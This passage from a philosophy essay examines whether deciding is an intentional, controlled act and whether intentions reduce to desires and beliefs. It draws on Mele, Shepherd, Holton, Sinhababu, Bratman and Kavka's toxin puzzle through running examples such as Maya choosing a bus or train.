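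The thesis that Maya must intend to decide before she can decide doesn't lead to a regress in which every decision requires an earlier one, because people can acquire intentions without deciding to. Seeing that she can't take both the bus and the train may be enough to make Maya intend to settle on one. People do sometimes decide to decide, for example when parents who have put off choosing a school agree to settle it on Sunday, but the thesis doesn't imply that they always must.

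The regress could return if Maya's general intention first had to produce a narrower one, to form *this* intention now, before she could intend to take the bus. Shepherd doubts that people have intentions to form intentions. He prefers to say that the intention to decide what to do produces the new intention directly. That ends the regress but leaves open how much control Maya has over which intention she gets.

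Hugh McCann avoided the regress differently. He held that deciding is intentional in itself and needs no earlier intention to make it so. On his view, when people decide, they intend both to decide and to decide exactly as they do, and these intentions are part of deciding. Shepherd finds this built-in intentionality mysterious, and McCann's account does seem to restate what it was meant to explain. But every explanation stops somewhere, and McCann could say that deciding is a reasonable place to stop.

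McCann also claimed that anyone who comes to intend to decide on something has thereby decided on it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests otherwise. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. Suppose you hear this at nine and plan to decide at eleven to drink the toxin. At eleven you realise that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and you find you can't decide to. It seems that at nine you intended to make a decision you hadn't made and never would.

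In the puzzle, you have an excellent reason to *decide* to drink the toxin but no reason to *drink* it. In *Deciding Under a Description* (2024), Matthew Heeney uses this difference to argue against the idea that an attitude towards deciding makes it intentional. Maya's intention to decide what to do gives her a reason to make some decision or other, and deciding to take the train would satisfy it just as well. But she decides to take the bus because it is quicker, and this is a reason for taking the bus. We might try giving her a more specific attitude, such as an intention to pick whichever option has more in its favour. Heeney argues that any attitude that solves the problem will fail for people who decide without considering alternatives. Mele and Coffman could reply that nobody decides in that way, since anyone unsettled about whether to do something has at least the alternative of not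 doing it. This reply depends on their claim that every decision starts from unsettledness.

### Al's coin

Mele also describes a case that seems to count against the prior-intention thesis. At a minute to noon, Al decides to toss a coin at noon, and he doesn't reopen the question. At noon he decides to hold on to the coin instead. He had no intention at that point to decide what to do, because he thought he had already decided. His intention to toss the coin also can't explain why he intentionally decided not to. If the case is possible, people can decide intentionally without any suitable prior intention.

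Mele argued that a certain kind of libertarianism about free will implies that people can decide against what they were settled on a moment before. Libertarians of this kind think that people sometimes act freely, and that they couldn't if the past and the laws of nature left only one possible future. The reasoning seems to be that if Al's future is open right up to noon, he can change course when he decides at noon. Mele only needed to show that this kind of libertarianism isn't clearly impossible, not that it is true.

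Coffman argues that the case is impossible. Al could *form* an intention to keep the coin only if he were unsettled, just beforehand, about whether to keep it. But he had settled that question and hadn't reopened it. He may have had some desire to keep the coin and known that he could, but that isn't the same as wondering whether to. On Coffman's view, we must have misdescribed what happened at noon. Perhaps Al did reopen the question for an instant, or perhaps he was like Alex, and one intention replaced the other without his doing anything.

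Mele can't easily resist this, because he says that uncertainty helps to prompt all decisions. He could say that he only meant the decisions people actually make, and that Al's case is merely possible. Someone who never accepted the link with unsettledness can more easily reply that Coffman has assumed what needed to be proved. If Al could reverse himself deliberately and without a moment's doubt, it would be natural to say that he decided to, and a definition of "decision" can't show that nobody could do this.

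### Toddlers and fruit

Coffman defends the prior-intention thesis but doesn't think the prior intention has to be about deciding. Young toddlers decide what to eat and wear, yet Coffman cites work by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues indicating that children typically acquire the concept of a decision between the ages of four and six. A child without the concept can't intend to make a decision, but she can still make one, just as she can believe things before she has the concept of a belief. One could reply that a two-year-old looking at two jumpers has some simpler idea of picking one, and that an intention to pick one is close enough. But if she is thinking only of wearing this one or that one, her intention is about jumpers and not about any mental act.

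Coffman uses an intention like this in place of Mele's. Suppose you want one piece of fruit and find an apple and a banana in front of you. You have some desire to eat just the apple and some to eat just the banana. In response, and without deciding to, you acquire an intention to eat either the apple or the banana. Acquiring it triggers your decision to eat the banana. The intention is only about fruit, so a toddler could have it.

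Coffman thinks an intention of this kind precedes every decision. Before you decide on the banana, you are unsettled about whether to eat it. Being unsettled involves considering a question, such as whether to eat the banana or the apple, and that question arises only if you are already committed to eating one of them. If this is right, an unsettled person always has an either-or intention that could trigger the decision.

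The last step is less convincing when the alternative is to do nothing. If Maya is unsettled about whether to visit her sister at all, her either-or intention would be to visit or not to visit, which she will fulfil whatever happens. Coffman could say that she intends either to go or to stay at home on purpose, and that she would fail if she were still undecided when the bus left. But many people who are unsure about a trip seem to have no such commitment and would be content never to decide.

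The decision also isn't intentional just because the intention triggers it. My intention to eat a banana may make my mouth water, but I don't salivate intentionally. Coffman needs deciding to be a step in carrying out the either-or intention, as reaching for the fruit is. That is plausible when you have to settle on one fruit before you can eat either. But even then, eating the apple would have fulfilled the same intention.

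### Acting without intending that very act

In a more recent paper, also called *Deciding*, Mele (2021) argues that ordinary decisions are counterexamples to the claim that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. Maya intentionally decides on the bus, but she never intended to decide on the bus. A sceptic could instead accept the claim and conclude that Maya's decision wasn't intentional. Mele thinks the claim is false anyway, because some other types of action are also counterexamples.

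Bratman had also rejected the claim. Suppose Bill vacuums his carpets knowing that this will make Beth sneeze, and counts that as a reason against vacuuming. Bratman and Gilbert Harman would say that Bill makes her sneeze intentionally without intending to. But Bill does intend to vacuum, and Bratman held that people who act intentionally always intend *something* relevant. Mele now suggests that deciding may be the only kind of action that provides real counterexamples to this weaker claim. He leaves open whether people can decide what to do without intending to decide, and asks what would stop someone from making a decision when no intention plays an important part in producing it. Coffman answers that the person would first have to be unsettled about what to do, and that intentions help to produce that unsettledness.

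Mele also thinks that deciding may be unusual because people never try to decide on a particular option in the way that they try to raise an arm. When people raise an arm, they try to raise it and succeed. Maya can still try to decide what to do, or try to get herself to decide to take the bus, perhaps by listing everything wrong with the train.

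## Do people control what they decide?

Most people would say that it is up to Maya whether she takes the bus or the train. Shepherd agrees, but he thinks this is surprisingly hard to explain. People control what they do if they can make their behaviour match what they intend. If Maya intends to step onto the bus and her foot starts to slip, she corrects it, because she already has an idea of where it should go. Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, similarly holds that people act intentionally by using a representation of what they are doing to guide what happens. She thinks deciding to go to the park can be intentional too. But until Maya decides to take the bus, she doesn't have that decision in mind as the one to make, so it isn't clear what could guide her.

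One of Shepherd's examples is Magic Johnson's play at the end of game four of the 1987 NBA Finals. Johnson had an open shot, but he was a bit far from the basket and six seconds was too much time to leave on the clock. He decided not to shoot. Four seconds later, and much closer, he took a hook shot. As he drove to the basket, he had a definite idea of the shot he was going to take and could use it to guide his movements. He had no such idea to guide his earlier decision. Before making it, he intended only to decide what to do, and deciding to shoot at once would have fulfilled that intention just as well.

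Harry Truman was in a similar position before he decided to drop atomic bombs on Japan instead of sending American troops to invade. He presumably intended to choose between these two options, but that intention couldn't guide him to one of them. Jenann Ismael compares this to trying to follow a path in the sand that your own footsteps create. Because the path forms wherever you step, you can't stray from it or use it to find your way.

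People's preferences may guide their decisions. In a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, a person's motivating reasons determine how they rank the options, and this ranking determines what they would choose. But deliberating can change the reasons. Someone who pictures an option may notice something new about it, or suddenly find it disgusting. What people prefer when they decide therefore depends partly on what they have thought about and when they stopped, and Shepherd wants to know how they control both.

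A general desire to do whatever is best doesn't do much to explain how people control their decisions, because it leaves open what is best. People can exercise self-control by sticking to their judgement about what is best when something tempts them, but that raises the question of how they control the judgement. And a man who has another drink against his better judgement still seems to control his decision, so control can't just be following one's judgement. McCann's claim that people intend to decide exactly as they do doesn't help either, because nothing earlier explains how they control which of these intentions they form.

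### Is a decision a reflex?

Galen Strawson draws the sceptical conclusion that what people experience as an act of choice is usually "just reflex; distinctively rational reflex". Wu sets out Strawson's reasoning in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. When you try to imagine a pink elephant, you supply the description and then wait for the image to arrive. Strawson compares this to throwing a dart, where you act by throwing it but don't perform a further action when it enters the board. The pros and cons often come to mind by themselves in deliberation, too. He allows that people act when they set their minds to a problem or bring their wandering thoughts back to it, but he thinks these actions only prepare for the thinking that follows.

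Strawson also appeals to experience. According to Seli (2017), he finds that very little of his mental life feels like something he does. This is weak evidence, because other people's experience differs. R. Jay Wallace thinks that finding you want some chocolate cake is passive, while resolving to eat a piece is something you do.

Wu objects that Strawson's argument would rule out far too many actions. Setting your mind to a problem may involve silently imagining key words and rehearsing inferences, which are the kinds of process that Strawson says aren't actions because they run automatically. The argument would also count against bodily actions, since when you reach for a glass, you don't separately control the path of your hand, its speed or the force of your grip. A pianist may even practise a left-hand passage until it becomes automatic, so that she can play the whole piece as she intends.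 Wu concludes that an action can be automatic in many respects and still be a form of control.

That solves the problem for action in general, but not necessarily for decisions. Wu is open to the view that people control their deliberation and that deciding is just how deliberation automatically ends. In 1980, Brian O'Shaughnessy denied that decisions are actions, apparently because of a problem like Shepherd's.

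A darts player doesn't need to control the dart after letting go, because she controls where it lands by aiming it. Maya might likewise not need control at the moment of deciding if she had aimed her deliberation at the bus, but she didn't. If her decision is the automatic result of her deliberation, she seems to have less control over which option she ends up with than a good darts player has over the dart.

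### Deciding as a skill

Shepherd's solution starts from Randolph Clarke's example of Sue, who is dancing freely to the Grateful Dead. At one point she swivels her hips, intentionally but without having planned to. According to Clarke, Sue has a fairly small stock of familiar movements, and her intention to dance sets them off in a suitable order. The music and the positions of the other dancers affect what she does next. An intention that isn't about hips can therefore guide a hip swivel, because what Sue perceives helps fill in the details.

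Shepherd thinks deliberating is a similar skill. For example, Dave is choosing milk in a shop. He wants whole milk on his cereal, but he also wants to lose weight, and he has promised his wife that he will stop buying whole milk. If he forgets the promise, he has deliberated badly by his own standards. People often have more relevant considerations than they can hold in mind, so deliberating is partly a search for them. People search by imagining, comparing and hypothesising, which they have practised so often that they can do them as soon as they need to.

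Shepherd cites neurofeedback experiments as evidence that people control such mental operations in much the same way as they control movements. Participants see or hear a signal that tracks their own brain activity and can quickly learn to change that activity. They have even learned to control the firing rates of neurons in the medial temporal cortex. This supports the analogy between mental and bodily skill. But these participants could compare the signal with what they were trying to achieve, whereas someone who hasn't yet decided has no particular decision to compare anything with.

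On Shepherd's account, forming an intention is one more operation in the stock. Being able to form one quickly is useful, because time may run out and a poor decision may be better than none. People form an intention when they recognise an indication that doing so would be appropriate, and Shepherd argues that this recognition requires attention. He borrows an example from Joseph Levine. If a fly is in view, so are many other things, and you have to attend to the fly to think about *that fly*. Similarly, Maya has at least two plans in mind on Thursday night. If she recognises that adopting the bus plan would be appropriate, she must be attending to that plan or to a reason for it, such as its earlier arrival.

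Maya's intention to decide what to do then produces an intention to take the bus. According to Shepherd, it can produce something so specific because the new intention gets its content from the plan she was attending to. He also considers whether the general intention itself turns into the specific one, but finds this less plausible because deciding *fulfils* the intention to decide what to do.

This also distinguishes case B from case C, in which Maya just finds herself intending to catch the bus. She can acquire that intention without intending to decide anything and without attending to the bus in this way. Shepherd adds that Strawson and others who think deliberation includes some actions need a special reason to deny that its last step is one. The control problem was the best such reason, and Shepherd thinks he has removed it.

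### Control over when, or over which?

Suppose Maya has to book by ten. In one version, she compares the arrival times, notices that the bus gets in first, and decides to take it. In another, she hears an advertisement for the bus company at two minutes to ten, so she is thinking about the bus when she realises that she has to choose, and she decides to take it. In both versions, she intends to decide what to do, is attending to the bus, and recognises that it is time to decide. But she seems to control *which* option she chooses only in the first version. In the second, she seems to control only when she stops deliberating.

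Shepherd could reply that when Maya is swayed by the advertisement, she isn't properly attuned to what is relevant, like a dancer who stumbles because of a camera flash. Her control over which option she chooses would then come from her attention following her reasons. If the train had arrived first, she would have noticed that and taken the train. This seems right, but it is mostly a fact about how she deliberated. Wu could accept it and still call the decision the automatic end of a process she controls.

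Shepherd's treatment of ties raises the same doubt. On his account, someone who recognises that it doesn't matter which option she takes can decide on the one she is attending to. Since that recognition would have supported the other option just as well, what she decides depends on where her attention happened to be. Perhaps nobody could reasonably want more control than that over a tie, but we would want Truman to have had more control over his decision.

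I think Shepherd has shown how an intention to decide what to do can lead to a particular decision without an earlier intention to make *that* decision. But on his account, control means bringing what one does into line with what one intends, and a decision to take the train would have matched Maya's intention to decide equally well. Her control over which option she chooses must therefore come from something else, most plausibly her sensitivity to reasons while she deliberates.

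### Choosing without knowing what is best

Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, starts from a problem for the view that people deliberate, judge one option best, and then decide on it. If judging an option best already commits them to it, they have nothing left to choose. If it doesn't, choosing seems only to give them a chance to pick an option they judged worse, and it is hard to see why anyone would need or value that.

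Holton answers that people often choose without having judged any option best. Maya may find the bus cheaper and the train more comfortable and have no idea how to weigh comfort against money. Or she may know how to weigh them but not have time. She has to choose anyway, and Holton concludes that her beliefs and desires didn't determine her choice. His view is compatible with determinism, the idea that only one future is possible, as long as something besides her beliefs and desires helps determine the choice.

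The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a judgement alone, because on Sinhababu's rule, desires and beliefs push Maya toward an option whether or not she works out which is best. Holton also appeals to experience. As Ginet explains in a review of Holton's book (both titled *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*), people find that they choose differently on different occasions even when their conscious beliefs, desires and intentions are the same. Ginet points out that this doesn't show that someone could have chosen differently on a particular occasion, because something else may have determined the choice, possibly including desires and beliefs the person wasn't conscious of.

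Another objection is that people "satisfice", meaning that they take an option because they believe it is good enough, and that this belief determines what they do. Holton replies that the belief only makes an option eligible, and that several options are often eligible at once. This works against the simplest version of the objection, but if Maya's rule is to take the first acceptable option she finds, the rule and the order in which she looks are enough to determine the result. Holton also considers the worry that if choosing is an act, people must choose to choose, and so on endlessly. He denies that every act involves a choice, since habitual acts don't and acts of choice usually don't either.

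If Maya chooses without judging either option best, she may seem to be merely picking, as people do from a shelf of identical tins. Holton thinks people merely pick when they know that their method is effectively random. When they choose, they don't know this, and their method often isn't random. Experienced firefighters and nurses can make good choices without knowing how they do it. In *The Act of Choice*, an earlier handout, Holton describes a nurse who calls a doctor because she has unconsciously registered a pattern in a baby's skin colour. He doubts that this amounts to an unconscious belief about what is best, because it wouldn't change if she knew that the colouring was harmless in this baby. By 2009, he accepted that people in some such cases do have an unconscious belief about what is best. This concession is significant because a belief may fix the choice in those cases after all.

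Holton also argues that judgements about what is best often come after the choice. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people looked at four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the right by almost four to one. Holton suggests that they tended to choose the right-hand pair and then inferred that it must be the best. But Nisbett and Wilson had asked them to judge which pair was the best quality, so the bias might have affected their judgement directly. Holton thinks that choice and judgement probably influence each other back and forth, and that it may be vague exactly when someone made a choice. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with Mele's view that decisions are momentary.

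Tillmann Vierkant objects that Holton doesn't explain how unconscious information influences a choice that seems arbitrary to the person making it. If the information had no effect on her experience, she might as well toss a coin, and then she would lose the benefit of the information. The choices of Holton's firefighters don't seem arbitrary to them. One firefighter sees nothing especially dangerous about a fire but has a strong sense that he must get out. He leaves, and minutes later the house collapses. He is following a hunch rather than picking. Vierkant thinks that once we allow hunches like this to guide choices, we can't rely on arbitrary picking to explain why choice is an intentional act. Picking should also be as easy as throwing dice, but choosing is often hard.

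The charge about picking is a little unfair, since Holton distinguishes choosing from picking and needn't say that a choice feels arbitrary. The point about effort is stronger. Vierkant thinks the effort goes into what Pamela Hieronymi calls managerial control, which means acting to put one's mind in a good position to form an attitude. Maya can concentrate on the timetables, for example, or stop herself from reopening the question when more thought would be useless. She does these things intentionally, but she can't decide which option will strike her as better. On this account choosing is an act, but much of what Strawson said about where people's control over their thinking lies is still right.

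### The toxin

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, people can earn a million dollars by intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. They seem unable to form that intention, even though they do much harder things for much less money.

Kavka rules out obvious tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the relevant facts, or signing a contract that will cost you your possessions unless you drink. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds the condition that at midnight you must be convinced that you will have no reason to drink. This excludes people committed to carrying out whatever they intend, since their commitment would give them a reason to drink.

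Kavka's explanation was that intentions are based on reasons to *act*, so you can't intend to do something that you have no reason to do and good reasons not to do. Mele thinks this is too strong. Suppose Fred slips the toxin into tomorrow's tea and expects to have forgotten this by the time he drinks it. At midnight he intends to drink the toxin, although he knows he will have no reason to. Fred breaks the rule against forgetting and will drink the toxin unintentionally, but he does have an intention to drink it that isn't based on a reason to drink it.

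Mele's other character, Ted, follows the rules. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any toxin near him that won't kill him, so Ted is certain that he will drink this one. He can only choose whether to drink it intentionally, and he doesn't care about that for its own sake. People who are indifferent between two options can decide by tossing a coin, and Ted decides by thinking of the million dollars. He plans to drink the toxin at 12:01 in his kitchen, stirred into a milkshake to improve the taste. He has no reason to abandon the plan afterwards, because he would drink the toxin anyway. If he carries out the plan, he will drink the toxin intentionally but not for a reason, which Davidson thought was impossible.

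The milkshake is a slight problem because, if it makes the toxin taste better than it otherwise would, Ted seems to have a reason to drink it this way rather than wait for the genius. But Mele could leave the milkshake out, and the example would still show that ordinary people, unlike Ted, are convinced that they won't drink the toxin. Mele concludes that having no reason to drink is only an indirect obstacle to intending to drink. It leads people to expect that they won't even try, and, unconscious intentions aside, nobody can intend to do something while convinced that they won't try.

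The puzzle came out of debates about nuclear deterrence, and Mele credits Kavka with pointing out that a president might be in a position similar to Ted's. If the president were convinced that surviving generals would retaliate against a nuclear attack whatever he ordered, he could form the intention to retaliate because having it would deter an attack, not because he saw any point in retaliating.

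The puzzle is also a problem for Shepherd's claim that people can form intentions at will when something indicates that it would be appropriate. The offer of a million dollars strongly indicates that it would be appropriate to *intend* to drink the toxin. Shepherd would have to say that the indication must favour the plan itself, which fits his view that people attend to a plan or a reason for it. He could then use Mele's explanation of why the prize usually isn't enough to produce the intention.

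### Can people want a means at will?

Suppose the billionaire pays you for *wanting*, at midnight, to drink the toxin as a means to something else. You want the money and believe this want would get it for you, so you may well come to want to have the want. But you don't believe drinking would get you anything, so you don't come to want to drink. Sinhababu's rule gives the same result. Drinking makes no difference to your chance of getting the money, so your desire for the money gives no force to drinking.

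This is less surprising than the original puzzle, because people don't usually come to want a means at will. To win the prize, you would have to change your beliefs, perhaps by finding a doctor who could convince you that the toxin cures something.

The limit on instrumental desires is also stricter than the one on intentions. Ted can intend to drink the toxin without seeing it as a means to anything, but he can't have an instrumental desire to drink it unless he sees it as a means. If someone hypnotized Ted into craving the toxin, he would want to drink it, but not as a means.

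At midnight, you might still hope that you will drink the toxin tomorrow, because that would be a sign that you now intend to drink it and will get the money. Dealy calls this a signatory desire, and it would probably disappear as soon as you checked your bank account. It wouldn't win you Kavka's prize either, because you can hope that you will drink the toxin without being settled on drinking it.

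## Is an intention anything more than desires and beliefs?

Ted's case shows that intending to do something isn't the same as having an instrumental desire to do it, but an intention might still consist of desires and beliefs combined in some other way. Bratman (1987) argued that it doesn't, because desires and beliefs couldn't explain how intentions control conduct, why people tend not to reconsider them (their "inertia"), or how people reason from them, as when someone who intends to take a bus to the library looks at the timetable and comes to intend to take a particular bus.

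Bratman imagines wanting to go to Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else then. When he sees that it is noon, he may still not regard the matter as settled, and may think seriously about taking the afternoon off and going to a concert. If he *intended* to go to Tanner, he would be disposed not to keep deliberating like this. So it seems that wanting something most doesn't amount to intending it.

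Mele gives a case in which intention differs more sharply from desire and belief. Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party later that day, and wants this more than anything that would rule it out. He thinks it would be wrong and decides to resist. But he has resisted such desires only about a quarter of the time, so he expects to humiliate Carl. Mele thinks that Alan doesn't intend to, because he has decided not to. Michael Ridge, who holds that intentions do consist of desires and beliefs, replied that Alan intends to humiliate Carl and is merely at odds with his own intention. Ridge argued that if Alan went through with it and then said he hadn't intended to, nobody would believe him. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, points out that this would be a judgement about what Alan intended at the party, whereas Mele's claim was about what he intended beforehand.

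### A desire in the right circumstances

Sinhababu defends the view that Bratman rejects, in the paper whose title announces that it explains everything. (By "everything", Sinhababu wrote in a blog post, he meant only the things that philosophers had attacked the view for not explaining.) On his account, someone intends that something happen if they meet three conditions:

1. They desire that it happen.
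2. They believe that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the desired thing more likely.
3. If they came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would move them to start behaving in that way, with no more practical reasoning.

On Friday, Maya wants to see her sister. She believes a bus will be at the stop at nine on Saturday and that getting on it would make the visit more likely. If she believed it was nine on Saturday and the bus was in front of her, she would get on without further thought. She therefore intends to see her sister. She also wants to catch the bus as a means of seeing her, so she intends to catch it too.

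Sinhababu identifies the intention with the desire, and treats the second and third conditions as circumstances that turn a desire into an intention. This is nearly the reverse of Chan's proposal that desires for means are really intentions. The second condition requires only that the behaviour make the outcome *more likely*. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out intends the ball to go in, although he knows it probably won't. His teammates would be upset to hear that he hadn't intended it to. The third condition requires only that people would *start* to act, so someone who tries to move and finds he is paralysed can still have an intention.

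The third condition also excludes people who have a desire and a relevant belief but haven't put them together, like the man who wants to get rid of his cough but doesn't connect this with his belief about honey. To form an intention, he only needs to combine the two in a step of reasoning. If human intentions arise this way, we don't need to suppose that deciding produces a special state.

Case B is more complicated because, before Maya decides, she has already combined her wish to see her sister with her belief about the bus, and also with her belief about the train. That is why she wants to take each of them as a means. So her decision can't consist in combining a desire with a belief. Instead, one of the two combinations must come to meet the third condition. On Thursday evening, either one would have left her wondering whether to head for the bus stop or the station. Now one of them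 would lead her to set off, perhaps because deliberating has made her care more about the fare or changed her view of which route is more reliable. On this picture, deciding is just the point at which one option comes to prevail over the other, and it doesn't require Mele's act of executive assent.

The third condition gives the right result about Tanner library. If Bratman would stop at noon to think about the concert, his desire and belief wouldn't move him without more reasoning, so he doesn't yet intend to go. Sinhababu himself replies more bluntly that desires move people when combined with beliefs about means, and that Bratman has shown only that a desire alone might not control conduct. Tolvanen thinks this is unfair because Bratman also considered adding beliefs. Bratman's complaint was that someone could have all the right desires and beliefs and still not be settled on what to do.

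The third condition meets that complaint by describing how a settled person would behave. Bratman could agree with the description, but he would deny that desires and beliefs are enough to make it true of anyone. Tolvanen worries that the condition may hide something else in a person's mind that makes the description true, in which case Sinhababu hasn't reduced intentions to desires and beliefs.

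### How desires lead to plans

According to Sinhababu, people reason from their intentions because desires direct attention. Someone may have long believed everything he needs to work out how to get into his house without a key, but work it out only when he is locked out. Desires have this effect even when people can't do anything to satisfy them. After the polls close, party supporters look at the early results and work out how many votes their party needs from the areas that haven't reported. Hume had also observed that a desire makes us "cast our view on every side" for whatever is connected with its object by cause and effect.

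If the intention to go to Tanner is a desire to go there, it will draw attention to ways of getting there, such as a bus that leaves at a suitable time. The desire and the belief that this bus would help then combine to produce a more specific intention to take it.

This is plausible, but desires that aren't intentions direct attention in the same way. In case B, Maya reads both timetables before she decides. Afterwards, she will probably check where the bus stops and lose interest in platforms. Her wish to see her sister is the same before and after, so it can't by itself explain why her planning has narrowed. Sinhababu also has to explain why settling on one option takes the others out of consideration.

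### What rules out the other options?

Sinhababu divides what Bratman calls inertia into two phenomena. The first is that people don't constantly reconsider their intentions. He thinks this hardly needs explaining, since people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either, unless new evidence or some interesting event makes them. The second, which he calls exclusion, is that having one intention usually stops people from forming or seriously considering a conflicting one. He explains exclusion by people's beliefs about what they are going to do.

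People who intend to do something usually believe that they will do it, and Sinhababu thinks this belief is enough to exclude rival plans, whether or not it is part of the intention. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike has no desire to go to the Tanner library, but believes that at noon he will intend to go and will be able to get there. He won't make other plans for noon, because he expects to be in the library. Similarly, someone who believes that he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then.

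If Sinhababu is right, exclusion should be only as firm as the belief. Tanya leaves her table to buy one drink. On the way to the bar, she switches from vodka to tequila and back several times, and her belief about what she will buy switches too. But when she firmly intends to accept an excellent job, she also firmly believes that she will, and she doesn't form conflicting intentions. Exclusion can also fail completely. Tim intends to stay at the cinema from six to eight and to be at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu says that Tim has inconsistent beliefs about his evening, and that inconsistent intentions are rare because inconsistent beliefs are. Tanya's drink is the least convincing example, because Bratman could say that she intended to buy *a* drink and hadn't yet decided which.

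King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks what happens when people don't expect to succeed. The basketball player doesn't believe his long shot will go in, so he has no belief that would stop him from also intending something incompatible and equally unlikely, such as missing by exactly six inches to the left. King suggests that the player also intends to *try* to score. The player believes he will try, and this belief could rule out trying to miss.

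In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018), Sinhababu instead accepts that people can have conflicting intentions when the odds are low. He imagines an opponent with an obscure disorder who will throw the shooter's teammate into the air in front of the basket if the shooter screams loudly enough. That would keep the ball out, but the foul would win the game for the shooter's team. If the shooter is as unlikely to scream loudly enough as he is to score, his best option is to shoot and scream. He then intends the ball to go in and also intends something that would keep it out.

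Bratman discussed people who sensibly attempt two things when they know they can't achieve both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that they intend to try each one but don't intend to do either. Hugh McCann objected that this requires too many states that are almost intentions. Sinhababu's description of the shooter is simpler, but it means that exclusion applies to intentions only when people are fairly confident of success.

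### Reconsidering without new information

Bratman thought that people who intend to do something are disposed not to deliberate about it again unless they learn something relevant. Sinhababu offers Susie as a counterexample. She has thought things through and intends to break up with Robert tonight, because he steals her money twice a week and spends it on cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. But when he grins and invites her into the bedroom, she may reconsider and tell herself that he is worth it, even though he behaves just as she predicted.

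Sinhababu explains this by arguing that vivid images strengthen people's desires for whatever they associate with those images. Seeing and touching Robert makes Susie want him more, while her desire to keep her money stays the same. He thinks this also explains why some intentions are more stable than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may reconsider after the first, because it has weakened his desire for food. Nancy Pelosi's intention to establish universal health care survived many discouraging events, because her desire for it didn't depend on how hungry she was or what was in front of her.

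Bratman claimed only that people are *disposed* not to reconsider, and a strong enough temptation can overcome that disposition. As Tolvanen says, Susie's intention may have had some inertia while it lasted. Her case is too extreme to show whether intentions have any inertia beyond that of the desires behind them.

Ridge tried to account for inertia by adding another desire. Tolvanen quotes his four conditions for intending to do something. People must want to do it, must not believe it is beyond their control, must want it more than anything they see as competing with it, and must want not to deliberate about it further unless relevant new information comes to light.

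Sinhababu thinks the fourth condition gives a false picture of what intending is like. Since desires direct attention, people who wanted not to deliberate would watch their own minds for signs of deliberation and look for ways to stop it. People do this occasionally, for instance when they are short of time and tell themselves to stop second-guessing, but they usually stop deliberating much more automatically. Someone with nothing better to do might not mind deliberating further, in which case Ridge would have to say that she doesn't intend anything. Tolvanen adds that Ridge doesn't require the desire not to deliberate to be stronger than any desire to continue, so a person could meet all four conditions and go on deliberating.

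These criticisms seem right, but they leave Sinhababu with less to hold an intention in place than Ridge had.

### Two options of nearly equal force

Bratman describes a driver heading for San Francisco who can take Route 101 or Route 280 and finds them equally good. He settles on 101, which means turning right at Page Mill Road. The two routes are still equally good when he reaches the turn. Bratman thinks that the driver doesn't normally weigh them again, and that it would be irrational for him to take 280 after all.

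Suppose Maya is in a similar position. Her desire to see her sister has a strength of 10, and the bus and the train would each raise her chance of seeing her by 0.4. By the product rule, this desire gives each option a force of 4. She also wants to save money and to sit comfortably, each with a strength of 2. The bus would raise her chance of saving money by 0.5, and the train would raise her chance of sitting comfortably by the same amount. This adds 1 to the force of each option, for a total of 5.

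The forces won't stay at 5, because things Maya sees will temporarily strengthen one desire or the other. Suppose that on Thursday night she chooses the bus, and that she learns nothing new after that. The table shows how the forces change and which option Maya intends to take under each theory.

| When | What Maya sees | Bus | Train | Desire-belief account | Planning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
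| Thursday night | The bank balance she already knew | 5.2 | 5.0 | Bus | Bus |
| Friday noon | A poster of wide train seats | 5.0 | 5.3 | Train | Bus |
| Friday evening | The jar where she keeps her savings | 5.2 | 5.0 | Bus | Bus |
| Saturday, 8:40 | Armchairs in a café window | 5.0 | 5.2 | Train | Bus |

At 8:40 on Saturday, she reaches a corner where she can turn left for the bus stop or right for the station. On Sinhababu's account she turns right, while on the planning theory she turns left unless something makes her reopen the question. Her belief that she will take the bus doesn't change Sinhababu's prediction. He says that when the forces are nearly equal, slight fluctuations can make people abandon an intention along with the belief that accompanied it. This is how he explains Tanya's behaviour on the way to the bar.

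Friday is a bigger problem for Sinhababu than Saturday. If Maya believed at noon on Friday that it was already time to leave, she would head for the station, so she fails the third condition for intending to take the bus. She therefore stops intending to take the bus when she sees the poster and starts again that evening, even if she never thinks about it in between. Tolvanen makes the general point that, on this account, an intention lasts only while the desire behind it would be strong enough to produce action.

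Sinhababu might reply with a distinction from *Reply to Symposiasts* between a desire's baseline strength and its strength when something vivid amplifies it. If the third condition concerned only baseline strengths, the poster wouldn't affect what Maya intends. But her baseline forces are tied at 5, so she wouldn't intend to take either the bus or the train, even just after deciding on the bus.

Most people in Maya's position would probably turn left, but this alone wouldn't show that Bratman is right. Decisions usually give people new reasons to stick to them. If Maya has told her sister to meet the bus, her wish not to inconvenience her sister might add 1 to the force of taking it, and swings of 0.2 or 0.3 would no longer matter. A better test would use private decisions with no penalty for reversing them. Imagine many people who settle on the bus on Thursday, and whose forces then drift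 at random around 5. If people always intend whatever currently has the most force, about half of them should take the train. If intentions have inertia of their own, clearly more than half should take the bus without weighing the options again, including some for whom the train was slightly ahead when they reached the corner.

This test requires a way to measure desires that doesn't rely on what people do. Otherwise, a defender of the desire-belief account could always say that those who took the bus must have wanted to take it slightly more. Sinhababu thinks that desires also affect attention and feelings, so these could provide the measure. Suppose someone lingers over pictures of trains and would be a little pleased to hear that the bus was cancelled, but gets on the bus without a second thought. Her desires about the journey don't explain why she takes the bus. Sinhababu could say that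 she also wants to stick to her decisions, but he would need evidence of that desire, and his own objection to Ridge suggests that she would notice it.

### Knowing what one is doing

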